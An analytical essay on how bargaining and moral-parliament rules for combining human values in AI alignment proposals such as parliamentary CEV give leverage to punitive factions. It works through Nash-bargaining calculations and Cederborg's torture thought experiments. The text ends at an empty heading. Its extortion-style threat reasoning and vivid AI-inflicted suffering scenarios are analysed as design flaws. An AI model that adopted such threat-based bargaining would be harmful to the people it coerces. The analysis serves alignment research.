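# Punitive Factions in Bargaining and Moral-Parliament Methods of Combining Human Values

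## Combining values by bargaining, and what a punitive faction is

An AI that acts for many people needs a rule for turning their different values into a single course of action. It could count votes or add up everyone's satisfaction. It could also work out what people, or delegates representing them, would agree to if they bargained with one another, and then do that. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) applies this bargaining approach to current language models. One of its prompts has a model list everyone with a stake in a situation, list possible ways of handling it, and simulate the stakeholders negotiating for mutual benefit. More ambitious proposals would use a similar method to decide what a superintelligent system should do with the whole human future.

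Bargaining is appealing because nobody has to establish first whose values are correct, and each party can yield on matters it cares little about in return for matters it cares about a great deal. But some parties may be punitive factions, groups whose values include the suffering of other people. They may see that suffering as deserved punishment, like a man who holds that heretics deserve torment in hell, or want it out of hatred, like a man who would be glad to see a neighbouring people ruined. In a negotiation, such a group can offer to leave everyone else alone, and the others may concede a lot in return. How much they concede depends on the details of the bargaining rule.

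### Utility, the Pareto frontier and the disagreement point

Bargaining theory describes each person by a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number that is higher the more the person likes the outcome. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived these numbers from people's choices between gambles. His example is a man who expects to receive either a Buick or a Cadillac. If the man would be equally happy with a certain Buick or a 70 percent chance of the Cadillac and otherwise nothing, the Buick has a utility of 7 on a scale where nothing is 0 and the Cadillac is 10.

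The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Multiplying all the man's numbers by a thousand, or adding fifty to each, doesn't change the preferences they represent. So if he and his neighbour both rate a Buick at 7, we can't tell from those ratings which of them wants one more.

One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes someone better off and no one worse off, by each person's own values. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that have no Pareto improvements. Sensible bargainers will end up somewhere on it, since anywhere else they could make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Being on the frontier is a weak requirement, and it is even weaker when some bargainers have punitive values. An outcome in which a punitive faction torments everyone else can lie on the frontier, because every change from it would leave the faction worse off by the faction's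 own values.

Bargaining also requires a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. When two traders in a market fail to agree, each keeps his own goods. When an AI only imagines a negotiation, no real outcome settles the disagreement point, so the AI's designer must choose one from several candidates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give two reasons why the choice matters. A deal is eligible only if every party finds it at least as good as the disagreement point, and a party that stands to gain little compared with the disagreement point is in a stronger position than one that stands to gain a lot.

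### The Nash bargaining solution

Many deals may satisfy everyone better than no deal, and the theory has to pick one. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains, where a party's gain is its utility under the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point. For two equal parties and a disagreement point *d*, it is the outcome *x* with the largest value of

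(u₁(x) − u₁(d)) × (u₂(x) − u₂(d)).

Nash gave an example in which Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Some of these items are worth far more to one than to the other. The pen, for instance, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If they reach no deal, each keeps what he has and gains zero. Nash's solution is the deal that makes the product of their gains largest, in which Bill hands over everything except the box and Jack hands over everything except the hat.

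| Deal | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's solution | 12 | 5 | 60 | 17 |
| The same, but Bill keeps the ball | 14 | 4 | 56 | 18 |
| The same, but Bill also gives the box | 8 | 6 | 48 | 14 |

The two scales have no common unit, so the fact that Bill's gain is more than twice Jack's does not show that the deal is unfair. The last column is meaningful only if the scales share a unit. The product does not require this, because doubling all of Jack's numbers doubles every product and leaves the ranking of deals unchanged.

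Nash justified multiplying by showing that the product rule is the only one that meets four conditions, which Rasmusen (2020) restates compactly in *Back to Bargaining Basics*. Efficiency requires a deal on the Pareto frontier. Symmetry requires that swapping the labels on the two bargainers make no difference, so that people in identical positions gain equally. Invariance requires that the units used to measure each person's utility have no effect on the outcome. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the chosen deal stay the same if some of the other deals are removed from the list.

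The proof starts by rescaling each person's utility so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product of gains is (1, 1). No available deal can then have gains that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product above 1, which is the maximum. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose upper edge is the line where the gains sum to 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution for that larger set. By the fourth condition, (1, 1) is still the solution when the unavailable deals are removed.

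Of the four axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives is open to doubt. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the old objection that bargainers may lower their aspirations and settle for less when their best conceivable deal disappears. But the Nash solution also has support from models of how hard-headed people would haggle. In Rasmusen's model, two players split a pie, and each chooses how tough to be. Being tougher gets a player a larger slice but raises the risk that talks collapse and both get nothing. The player with the larger slice loses more from a collapse and so has less reason to be tough, and the only stable result is an equal split. The same reasoning suggests that a party that hardly minds a collapse, or looks forward to it, can be very tough with little to lose.

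When the parties differ in size, theorists use a weighted form of the rule and raise each gain to the power of that party's weight:

maximise (u₁(x) − u₁(d))^w₁ × (u₂(x) − u₂(d))^w₂ × …

In a population, a group's natural weight is its share of the people. Suppose two groups with weights *w* and 1 − *w* divide a pie, each cares only about its own slice, and neither gets any pie if they fail to agree. The rule maximises s^w × (1 − s)^(1 − w), where *s* is the first group's slice, and the maximum is at s = w. A group with 1 percent of the people therefore gets 1 percent of the pie. This result is a benchmark for leverage, meaning how much more a group gets from the procedure than its share of the population would give it. Leverage is zero here, and a group cannot gain any by splitting into two parties with identical wishes, because the two parties' exponents add up to the original one.

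Where a good compromise exists, the rule tends to select it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take two parties and three options with utilities (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), measured from the disagreement point. The middle option wins whenever each party has between 30% and 70% of the weight, so even a two-to-one majority cannot impose its first choice. It also has little reason to want to, since the compromise already gives it a utility of 0.7 out of a possible 1.

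The problem comes from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. Suppose Ann and Bob, with equal weights, divide 100 units that each values at face value. If both get 0 without a deal, each ends with 50. If Ann has an outside offer worth 40, the rule maximises (s − 40) × (100 − s), where s is her share, and she gets 70. If Ann's fallback is instead 0 and Bob's drops to −40, because something bad happens to him without a deal, the rule maximises s × (140 − s), and Ann again gets 70. She gains as much from a 40-unit drop in Bob's fallback as from a 40-unit rise in her own.

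Nash excluded cases like this. In the simple situation he analysed, neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so Bill cannot bargain by threatening to break Jack's knife. That assumption is reasonable for barter, but it is a large one to make when an AI has the power to reshape everyone's life and some of its beneficiaries want it to hurt the rest.

### The moral parliament

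The moral parliament began as a way for one person to decide how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. Bostrom (2009) presented it in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about joint work with his fellow philosopher Toby Ord, as a metaphor that seemed to get things "roughly right". Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how probable the person thinks the theory is. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who gives 90 percent probability to egoism and 10 percent to utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total happiness, would live mostly for himself. He might still donate part of his income to reducing the risk of human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give up influence on other issues in exchange for it.

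Under ordinary majority voting, the 10 utilitarian delegates in that example would have nothing to trade, since the other 90 could win without them. Bostrom therefore added an "extra trick". The delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the sketch into a fuller proposal in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They prefer proportional-chances voting, in which each delegate casts a single vote and a lottery weighted by the votes picks the winner. Before voting, delegates may trade support on one motion for support on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Newberry and Ord also keep the pretence that the lottery is real. Actually holding it would occasionally select something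 that almost everybody abhors, and the delegates' belief in it is enough to shape the negotiation. Real delegates would eventually see through the deception, but because the parliament is imaginary, its designer can stipulate that they do not.

Newberry and Ord defend proportional chances voting first as a protection for minorities. Under plurality voting, any group with more than half the votes decides every outcome, while under proportional chances voting every vote changes the odds. This rewards compromise, since even a party with a large majority has reason to make concessions until it no longer dreads any ballot that could be drawn. They have in mind delegates who disagree about ethics in the usual ways, but the incentive to make concessions would be just as strong if the dreaded ballot called for mass torture.

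Their other reason is that the parliament resists fanaticism. The leading rival approach multiplies the probability of each moral theory by the stakes the theory assigns to a choice, and adds up the results. A theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a human being could then govern a person's whole life, even if the person thought it almost certainly false. In the parliament, a theory's power comes from its number of delegates, so raising all its stakes does not give it more power. The Nash solution shares this merit, because its result does not depend on the scale of anyone's utilities. But both methods are still sensitive to the ratio between stakes within a single party's view. A delegate who thinks one outcome is a hundred times as bad as another is good will give up nearly everything else to avoid the bad one.

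Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and favour the pie. Another 30 care about vertebrates but not clams, and favour the linguine. Ten care about all animals and accept only the curry, and 20 forbid pork and accept either of the other dishes. Kira would eat the pie if she followed her most probable theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, which is the first choice of few delegates but which none strongly opposes. They offer this as a reasonable guess, because the example does not specify how much the choice matters under each theory.

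In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), the published version of their earlier manuscript, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the parliamentary approach "extremely underspecified" and set voting aside in favour of the weighted Nash solution. Greaves's lecture slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, link the parliament to the imagined lottery. If negotiations fail, each delegation votes for its own favourite option, and each favourite wins with a probability equal to that delegation's share of the seats. This is the random-dictator point, a disagreement point at which one participant, drawn by lot, decides everything. Combining it with the weighted Nash solution makes it possible to calculate what the parliament would choose.

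One of Greaves's examples shows the calculation working well. A person is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality, and faces two choices at once: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to preventing human extinction or to the local poor. Utilitarianism puts most weight on the donation, and common-sense morality on the killing. If one theory decides both choices, the utilities are (10, −10) or (−10, 10), so the random-dictator point is worth 0 to each. The Nash solution selects letting the two die and donating to prevent extinction, which gives (9, 9). Each theory gets one point less than its ideal but avoids the outcome worth −10. With only two options, the theories would have nothing to trade, and the result would stay at the random-dictator point.

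The approach remains in contention as a theory of one person's moral uncertainty. Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament voting on separate questions can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that bundling every question into one vote removes the inconsistency but makes the decision unmanageable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leaned towards a version of the rival approach in their 2019 manuscript, but by 2024 they regarded the question as open. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops a new bargaining method for people who think resources should be divided in proportion to credence, which is how many philanthropists already divide their money.

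### From one person's doubts to the values of humanity

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, moved the discussion from one mind to a whole population. In the paper of that name, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and should act where those improved wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so helping Fred means giving him box B. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent.

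That leaves open how to weigh wishes that still conflict after extrapolation. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference page on the proposal, drew on Bostrom's parliament to address this. In its benign example, someone who cares intensely about animals need not seize control of the AI to protect them, because hardly anyone else would gain much from hurting animals, and a small group with strong feelings could use its limited influence on that one issue. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, called the combination of CEV and the parliament PCEV, for parliamentary CEV. In his description, delegates for billions of people negotiate under the imagined lottery and hold a single vote on what kind of successor AI to build.

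Moving the parliament from one person's head to a population changes two things, and both favour a punitive faction. First, a theory in one person's head has only as much weight as that person gives it, and most people give almost none to the theory that their neighbours deserve eternal torture. In a population, the weights depend on how many people hold each view, so those who do believe it get their full share of delegates. Second, the delegates in PCEV represent people rather than moral theories like Kira's, and the parliament votes on what will happen to those people, so the losing side can be harmed.

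Extrapolation might shrink the faction before bargaining begins. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his true motive is hatred, that he believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at his former self. The AI would then leave the killing out of Fred's volition. But this result depends on what Fred believes. If he held on reflection that Steve deserves to suffer, more knowledge and clearer thinking might strengthen his wish instead. How many people are like that is an empirical question that neither the 2004 essay nor the Arbital page resolves.

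### Sincere punishers, strategic threats and negative skew

People who say they will harm others unless they get their way may be sincere punishers or may be making strategic threats. A sincere punisher wants the harm for its own sake and would inflict it even if threatening it could gain nothing. Someone making a strategic threat does not want the harm for itself but commits to it to win concessions. For example, a racketeer who offers a shopkeeper "protection" does not want to burn down the shop, because a fire would bring the police. Someone who hates the shopkeeper might burn it down without ever demanding money.

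The racketeer and the man with the grudge can behave identically. One way to tell them apart is to ask what each would do if his victims could never hear the threat or respond to it. The racketeer would leave them alone, but the man with the grudge would still attack them. Some cases are mixed, since a sincere punisher can also exaggerate his desire to harm others in order to extract larger concessions. A person who supports prisons only because they prevent crime belongs to neither group, since he would gladly give up the punishment if he could have the safety without it.

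The distinction determines which remedies could work in a bargaining rule. If shopkeepers reliably refuse to pay, racketeers have no reason to threaten them, and a rule under which threats gain nothing can work on the same principle. Such a rule does not stop the man with the grudge, because he does not want a payment. His wish to harm enters the calculation as an ordinary preference, like another person's wish for a garden. It affects the result as long as the procedure counts it and the disagreement point gives him some chance of satisfying it. The fanatics in Cederborg's thought experiment are people of this sort. They hold as a moral position that heretics should suffer as much as possible, and a delegate who votes accordingly is representing them faithfully, not bluffing.

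The last piece is negative skew in the victims' values. A person's values have negative skew when the same resources can make things far worse for them than they can make them better. The term comes from Yudkowsky's note, added to the Arbital page in 2023 in response to Cederborg. In his example, an ally can use some quantity of resources to give a person at most +1, while an enemy with the same quantity can give her −100. Anyone who would refuse a day of the greatest pleasure if it came with a day of the worst torture has negatively skewed values to some degree.

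Negative skew matters because bargaining under an imagined lottery uses expected values. If the worst a hostile group could do to a person were worth −1 to her, a 1 percent chance of it would lower her expected value by 0.01, and she would concede almost nothing to avoid it. At −100, the same chance lowers her expected value by 1, which is as much as the best available future is worth to her. This is why Cederborg could argue that a tiny number of fanatics would be able to dictate terms to everyone else.

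## How much a small punitive minority could extract

### Fanatics and heretics

The thought experiment in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* assumes that every person in PCEV has a delegate who represents their interests perfectly. This rules out errors in extrapolating people's wishes or turning them into utilities, so any remaining problem must come from the negotiation itself.

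A small number of the people are fanatics who consider everyone else a heretic and want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as it can. Cederborg calls this outcome the maximum punishment. He also describes a lesser punishment, which is still horrible but far less severe than the worst a superintelligent AI could devise. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of the lesser one.

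All the delegates believe that a lottery weighted by votes will decide the outcome. A fanatic's delegate therefore expects a vote for maximum punishment to create a small chance of it, and will cast that vote unless somebody offers something better. A heretic's delegate sees that this vote could leave the heretic at the mercy of an AI that uses all its ingenuity to hurt her. Outvoting the fanatics wouldn't remove this danger, because even one ballot in a hundred may be drawn. The heretic's delegate can remove it only by getting the fanatics' delegates to vote for something else.

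The fanatics will settle for the lesser punishment only if it is likely to win, which requires most of the heretics' delegates to vote for it too. So each of those delegates compares a small chance of the maximum punishment with a near certainty of the lesser one. If the small chance looks worse, even a careful, loyal delegate will vote to have her own client punished. The lesser punishment then wins by a large majority, although nearly everyone it falls on would have preferred no punishment.

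According to Cederborg, the only limit on how bad the lesser punishment can be is that the AI must be able to think of something far worse. In his illustration, PCEV creates 10¹⁵ new minds for every heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible. It then subjects them, for 10¹⁵ subjective years, to the most horrific treatment the heretic can comprehend. As long as the maximum punishment is much worse than even this, the difference between the lesser punishment and the heretic's favourite future is small by comparison, so she counts as nearly indifferent between them in the negotiation.

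### Paying to avert a vote that would lose

The fanatics have no power under the real voting rule. If 1 percent of the delegates vote for maximum punishment and the other 99 percent vote for a decent future, the decent future always wins. The heretics' delegates could refuse to negotiate and their clients would still be safe. They negotiate because the parliament is designed so that they believe a random draw will decide the outcome, although no draw will take place.

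Bostrom had the most popular option win, rather than drawing the winner by lottery, to "avoid paying the cost of the randomization". This makes no difference to the result in Cederborg's case, because the delegates strike a deal and all vote for the lesser punishment, which would win under either method. The plurality rule would protect people from the fanatics' votes only if the fanatics voted for the harsher punishment, and the other delegates have already agreed to the lesser one to prevent that.

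Here the parliament does what Newberry and Ord hoped it would. The other members "bargain with even small minorities", and in the end no fanatic votes for the most extreme option.

In a footnote, Newberry and Ord also resist the name "random dictator" for their voting method, though they grant that the mathematics is similar. A dictator gets his way entirely, whereas the ballot drawn at random in their parliament may contain a compromise that the delegates worked out beforehand. The distinction is fair for Kira's dinner, where the compromise is a lentil curry. But the terms of a compromise depend on what each side expects without one, and the heretics' delegates expect a 1 percent chance of a dictator who wants heretics tormented.

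Cederborg accepts that his thought experiment fails without the imagined lottery. He doesn't think dropping the lottery would solve the problem, because even a narrow hostile majority would then have no need to bargain. Other disagreement points are possible, but Cederborg's own fix keeps the lottery and restricts which preferences about a person the AI may take into account.

### Yudkowsky's note

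Yudkowsky conceded the point in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He uses the term "spoilants" for agents who genuinely want the reverse of what other people want, or whose own projects happen to bring about what other people want least. Spoilants therefore need not be malicious. A group that wanted to fill the universe with something beautiful to itself and agonising to everyone else would have the same leverage in the negotiation as a group that hated everyone else.

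Yudkowsky supposes that 1 percent of the population would like to create hell for everybody but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. For an ordinary person, the imagined lottery is then worth slightly less than nothing, because the 1 percent chance of hell more than cancels out the 99 percent chance of heaven. The 1 percent can therefore "steal the entire future", in his words, by demanding all resources for their own purposes in return for not harming anyone, and the others' delegates will have reason to agree.

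These figures are just past the threshold at which the argument starts to work. If hell were 99 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery would be worth exactly 0, the same as getting nothing. If hell were 50 times as bad, the lottery would be worth 0.49, and nobody would hand over the whole future to avoid it.

Yudkowsky calls this a "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start a negotiation from the random-dictator point. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that this may include him. The Arbital entry dates from 2016 and Bostrom's sketch from 2009, so the flaw had been in public view for years. In a follow-up, *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024), Cederborg discusses the delay in finding the problem and sees no particular reason to think that anyone was bound to find it.

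### The 1 percent example

Yudkowsky's figures set an upper limit on what a punitive minority could extract, but it might get much less. Estimating what it would actually get requires a bargaining rule, and neither his note nor Cederborg's post applies one to numbers. The new calculation here applies the weighted Nash solution to Yudkowsky's figures.

Sincere punishers make up 1 percent of the population, and there are three possible outcomes.

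| Outcome | What happens | Utility to the others | Utility to the punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | The others get the future they like best | 1 | 0 |
| Tribute | The punishers use all resources as they please but harm nobody | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hell | The punishers torment everyone else | −100 | 1 |

The punishers' utility of 0.5 for tribute means they would be equally happy with certain tribute or a coin toss between hell and the good future. At the random-dictator point, expected utility is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 for the others and 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for the punishers.

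Certain tribute gives the others 0 and the punishers 0.5. Both sides prefer that to the random-dictator point, so Yudkowsky is right that the others would accept it. But they would also accept many gentler deals, in which tribute has a probability *q* and the good future has the rest. The others then get 1 − q and the punishers get 0.5q. The punishers will refuse any *q* below 0.02, because a 2 percent chance of tribute is worth just as much to them as their 1 percent chance of hell. The others would tolerate a *q* of up to 1.01, which is more than certainty. The weighted Nash solution is the *q* that maximises

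(1.01 − q)^0.99 × (0.5q − 0.01)^0.01.

When two groups divided a pie, a group with 1 percent of the weight got 1 percent of it. Here the groups divide the range between 0.02 and 1.01, and the solution lies 1 percent of the way along it, at q = 0.0299. So the punishers get about a 3 percent chance of tribute. The deal does not include hell, because the others would lose 101 units of utility for each unit the punishers gained through it, compared with 2 units through tribute.

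A group of the same size that wanted only the resources would have got a 1 percent chance of them. The wish to torment everybody else therefore triples the punishers' share. That gives them substantial leverage, and it is shameful to reward such a wish, but the others still keep 97 percent of the good future.

The small figure depends heavily on the weights. If the rule treated the punishers and the others as two equal parties, as Nash's original version does, the solution would lie halfway along the range, and the probability of tribute would be 51.5 percent. In a moral parliament whose designers haven't said how its delegates bargain, the probability could be anywhere from 2 to 100 percent. If the punishers' delegates could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, they could insist on guaranteed tribute.

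### When the punishers would get everything

The same steps work for any figures. Let *p* be the punishers' share of the population, *K* the badness of hell, and *t* the value of tribute to the punishers, on the scale where hell is worth 1 to them. At the random-dictator point the others have 1 − p(1 + K) and the punishers have *p*. The punishers will accept any probability of tribute from p/t upwards, and the others will accept any up to p(1 + K). The weighted Nash solution lies a fraction *p* of the way from the lower figure to the upper one:

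L = p/t + p × [p(1 + K) − p/t] = p²(1 + K) + p(1 − p)/t.

*L* is the probability of tribute. It is also the others' expected loss, because tribute costs them exactly the 1 unit that the good future is worth. The formula holds until *L* reaches 1, when tribute is certain. With p = 0.01 it gives these results:

| Badness of hell (K) | Value of tribute to punishers (t) | Probability of tribute |
|---|---|---|
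| 100 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 52% |
| 9,801 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100% |

If the punishers value tribute half as much as hell, the rule gives them the entire future once hell is about 9,800 times as bad as the good future is good. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt asked whether a moral theory in which a person has only 1 percent credence could ever win outright. They found that it could if the disagreement point was bad enough for the theory the person thought far more likely. Their general inequality gives the same threshold when applied to the utilities in the 1 percent example. They call the result unsurprising, since the majority theory then "has a very weak bargaining position", but acknowledge that this will not console anyone who finds it objectionable.

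The bottom rows of the table show that Yudkowsky's conclusion can hold with a less extreme hell if the punishers are hard to buy off. If they care so little for resources that tribute is worth only a hundredth as much to them as hell, the others must guarantee tribute just to match what a 1 percent chance of hell is worth to the punishers. The conclusion then holds at Yudkowsky's own figure of 100.

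In the discussion under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg describes Steve, who is in much the same position as the punishers here. Steve wants everyone else punished but will instead accept a bonus that hurts nobody, such as extra influence over what happens to distant galaxies. Cederborg observes that the more hateful Steve is, the larger his bonus will be. The formula gives the same result whether "hateful" means that Steve wants worse things to happen to people, which raises *K*, or that he cares less about anything else, which lowers *t*. Both changes raise *L*.

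The size of the faction matters more than one might expect, because the term containing *K* also contains the square of *p*. If the punishers were one person in a thousand, the others would accept certain tribute once *K* passed 999, but the weighted Nash solution would not impose it until *K* was close to a million. This gives some support to a commenter's argument that true fanatics are rare, so their votes count for little.

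Cederborg replied that PCEV will always give the largest bonus to whoever most wants to hurt others, even in a population with no religion. Cederborg is right about the direction of the bias, but the commenter has a point about its size, which for a fixed hell shrinks quickly as the faction gets smaller. How many such people would remain after reflection is a separate, factual question.

### Punishment by degrees

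With only three outcomes available, there is a limit to what the others can lose. Once tribute is certain, making hell a million times worse would not change the deal. But Cederborg's fanatics want heretics to suffer, rather than to gain resources for themselves, and the amount of suffering can vary.

So let a punishment of severity *s* take the place of tribute, where *s* runs from 0 for the good future to 1 for hell. Severity stands for how much the others lose, so a punishment of severity *s* costs them (K + 1)s. Suppose that it is worth √s to the punishers. They get most of their satisfaction early on, and a punishment of one hundredth of the full severity gives them a tenth of the satisfaction of hell. The random-dictator point is the same as before. Measured from there, the others gain (K + 1)(0.01 − s) and the punishers gain √s − 0.01, and the weighted Nash solution maximises

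[(K + 1)(0.01 − s)]^0.99 × (√s − 0.01)^0.01.

Raising *K* multiplies this product by the same factor at every level of severity, so it doesn't change which level gives the largest product. The maximum is at s ≈ 0.000186 whatever *K* is, which makes the agreed punishment about 1/5,400 as severe as the worst one available.

| Badness of hell (K) | Agreed severity | The others' loss under the deal | The most they would accept losing |
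|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000186 | 0.019 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.000186 | 1.86 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000186 | 186 | 10,000 |

When hell is 100 times as bad as the good future is good, the others lose about 2 percent of what the good future is worth to them. At 10,000 times, they lose more than all of that value and would be better off with nothing. At one million times, the compromise leaves them at about −185, which is worse than hell was in the original example.

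These figures are consistent with Cederborg's claim that the lesser punishment is limited only by the AI's capacity to devise something far worse. The danger also seems to grow with the AI's abilities, because a more capable AI could presumably carry out worse punishments, and the punishment that the delegates agree on worsens in proportion to the maximum.

This happens because the Nash solution ignores the units of each party's utility. That property limits the influence of fanatical moral theories, but here it puts the victims at a disadvantage. Making hell a thousand times worse affects the victims' utilities in almost the same way as a change of units, so the rule gives them no extra protection.

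The square root is only an assumption, and it favors a mild outcome. If the punishers valued suffering in direct proportion to its severity, no compromise would be better for both sides than the lottery. The agreed severity would be 0.01, and at K = 100 the others would lose 1.01 instead of 0.019, more than fifty times as much.

A more important assumption is that the punishers want harsher punishments as the AI becomes able to inflict them. Some might be nearly as content with a fixed, moderate punishment as with the worst conceivable one. That punishment would play the same role as tribute, and the others' loss would again be limited. The loss grows without limit only if the punishers always want a certain fraction of the worst punishment available. Cederborg makes a related point in his later comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, where he writes that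 PCEV gives most influence to those with the most "insatiable" determination to hurt others.

### Whether the stakes have to be astronomical

One commenter thought the argument was a case of Pascal's mugging. In that puzzle, a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by naming stakes so large that even a tiny chance of them outweighs the money. The usual defence is a bounded utility function, which puts a floor on how bad any outcome can be. The commenter argued that the lesser and the maximum punishment would then have almost the same utility, so nobody would accept the lesser one to avoid a small chance of the maximum.

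Cederborg answered that one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is not a minute chance. He granted that the delegates wouldn't agree to the lesser punishment if it were close to the floor. But he expected a wide gap, because the lesser punishment includes only things that a heretic can comprehend, while a clever AI trying to horrify her would not be limited to those. The extrapolated delegate, who understands much more than the heretic does, makes the comparison.

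The calculation with degrees of punishment suggests that the objection only partly succeeds. A floor limits *K*, so it may rule out the horrors in Cederborg's illustration. It doesn't rule out a deal, because the delegates can agree on something milder, a small fraction of the way down to the floor. How well a bounded utility function protects the others therefore depends on how low its floor is. If the floor is 100 times as far below nothing as the best future is above it, the others lose little, but if it is 10,000 times as far, they would still do better with nothing than with the deal.

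Some readers of the post had focused on the 10¹⁵ years of torture, so a reviewer suggested an example without large numbers. The reviewer thought that five people and two goods, say cake and spanking, would be enough to show the problem if one of the five was a sadist. The reviewer gave no figures, but they are easy to add.

Five friends with equal weight in the decision have one cake to share. Four of them value the whole cake at 1, smaller pieces in proportion, and being spanked at −1. The fifth, a sadist, likes cake just as much and would enjoy spanking the other four as much as eating a whole cake. If one friend were drawn at random to decide for the group, any of the first four would take the whole cake, while the sadist would take it and also spank the other four.

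At the random-dictator point, each of the four therefore has one chance in five of the cake and one chance in five of a spanking, for an expected value of 0. The sadist has one chance in five of an outcome worth 2 to him, for an expected value of 0.4, so he won't accept less than 40 percent of the cake. The Nash solution gives him 52 percent and the others 12 percent each. If he had liked only cake, everyone would have received 20 percent. If a spanking were twice as bad for the four, he would get 68 percent, and if it were four times as bad, he would get the whole cake.

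Nobody gets spanked in any of these deals, and the probabilities and stakes are all ordinary. The four friends could have outvoted the sadist at any time, but they lose their cake because they bargain as though he might get a turn to decide.

### Setting the victims against one another

So far, the victims have all had the same interests. Cederborg also considers a case in which their interests differ. Half of the heretics are mild and would convert to the fanatics' creed if that would spare them, while the other half are severe and would never convert. The fanatics offer the mild heretics a deal in which those who convert will escape punishment and the AI will hurt the severe heretics as much as possible, subject to a few restrictions, such as a limit on the kinds of minds it may create and torture in order to hurt them.

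This is the only way the mild heretics' delegates can remove the chance that a powerful AI will use all its creativity against the people they represent. If conversion is only a small sacrifice for those people, the delegates will agree. Suppose that fanatics are 1 percent of the population and the rest are divided evenly between mild and severe heretics. The fanatics and mild heretics together have 50.5 percent of the votes. They would have the better odds in the imagined lottery and would also win under the real plurality rule, and the severe heretics could not save themselves by refusing to take part.

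The Nash solution offers severe heretics some protection that voting doesn't, because they would have to find the bargain no worse than a 1 percent chance of maximum punishment. In a moral parliament, a coalition needs only enough votes, so a punitive faction can offer some of its victims safety at the expense of the others. The figures from the 1 percent example may therefore understate what such a faction could achieve in a parliament.

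Cederborg's last variation returns to the animal advocate, whom Arbital used to show how well the parliament serves a minority with strong feelings. He imagines two advocates who sound alike. Todd opposes the suffering of any sentient being. Jeff says he does too, but he really wants other people to have the correct morality. Jeff assumes that everyone would want to protect animals if they were better informed. When he discovers that many people would still choose to eat meat after learning all the facts and thinking them over, he decides that they deserve to be punished.

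In ordinary politics it is nearly impossible to tell a Jeff from a Todd, and Cederborg thinks treating everyone as a Todd is a sensible rule of debate. In PCEV, however, the others would concede little to prevent a future chosen by Todd, because hardly anyone would dread it, but they would concede a great deal to prevent one chosen by Jeff. Cederborg concludes that a single Jeff would have far more power than a large number of Todds, and that even in a movement made up almost entirely of Todds, the few Jeffs would account for most of its influence on the outcome.

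## Choosing the outcome that applies if no deal is reached

In the 1 percent example, when the no-deal outcome is the random-dictator point, bargaining raises the punishers' chance of tribute from 1 to 3 percent. A designer could keep the weighted Nash solution but choose a different no-deal outcome.

One formula covers most of the alternatives. Suppose the disagreement point is worth *a* to the others and *b* to the punishers. The punishers value tribute at 0.5, so they will refuse any probability of tribute below 2b. The others lose 1 unit if tribute replaces the good future, so they will refuse any probability above 1 − a. The solution is the probability 1 percent of the way from 2b to 1 − a, capped at 1. Lowering *a* or raising *b* helps the punishers, and raising *b* helps them far more.

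### Whether any fact settles the choice

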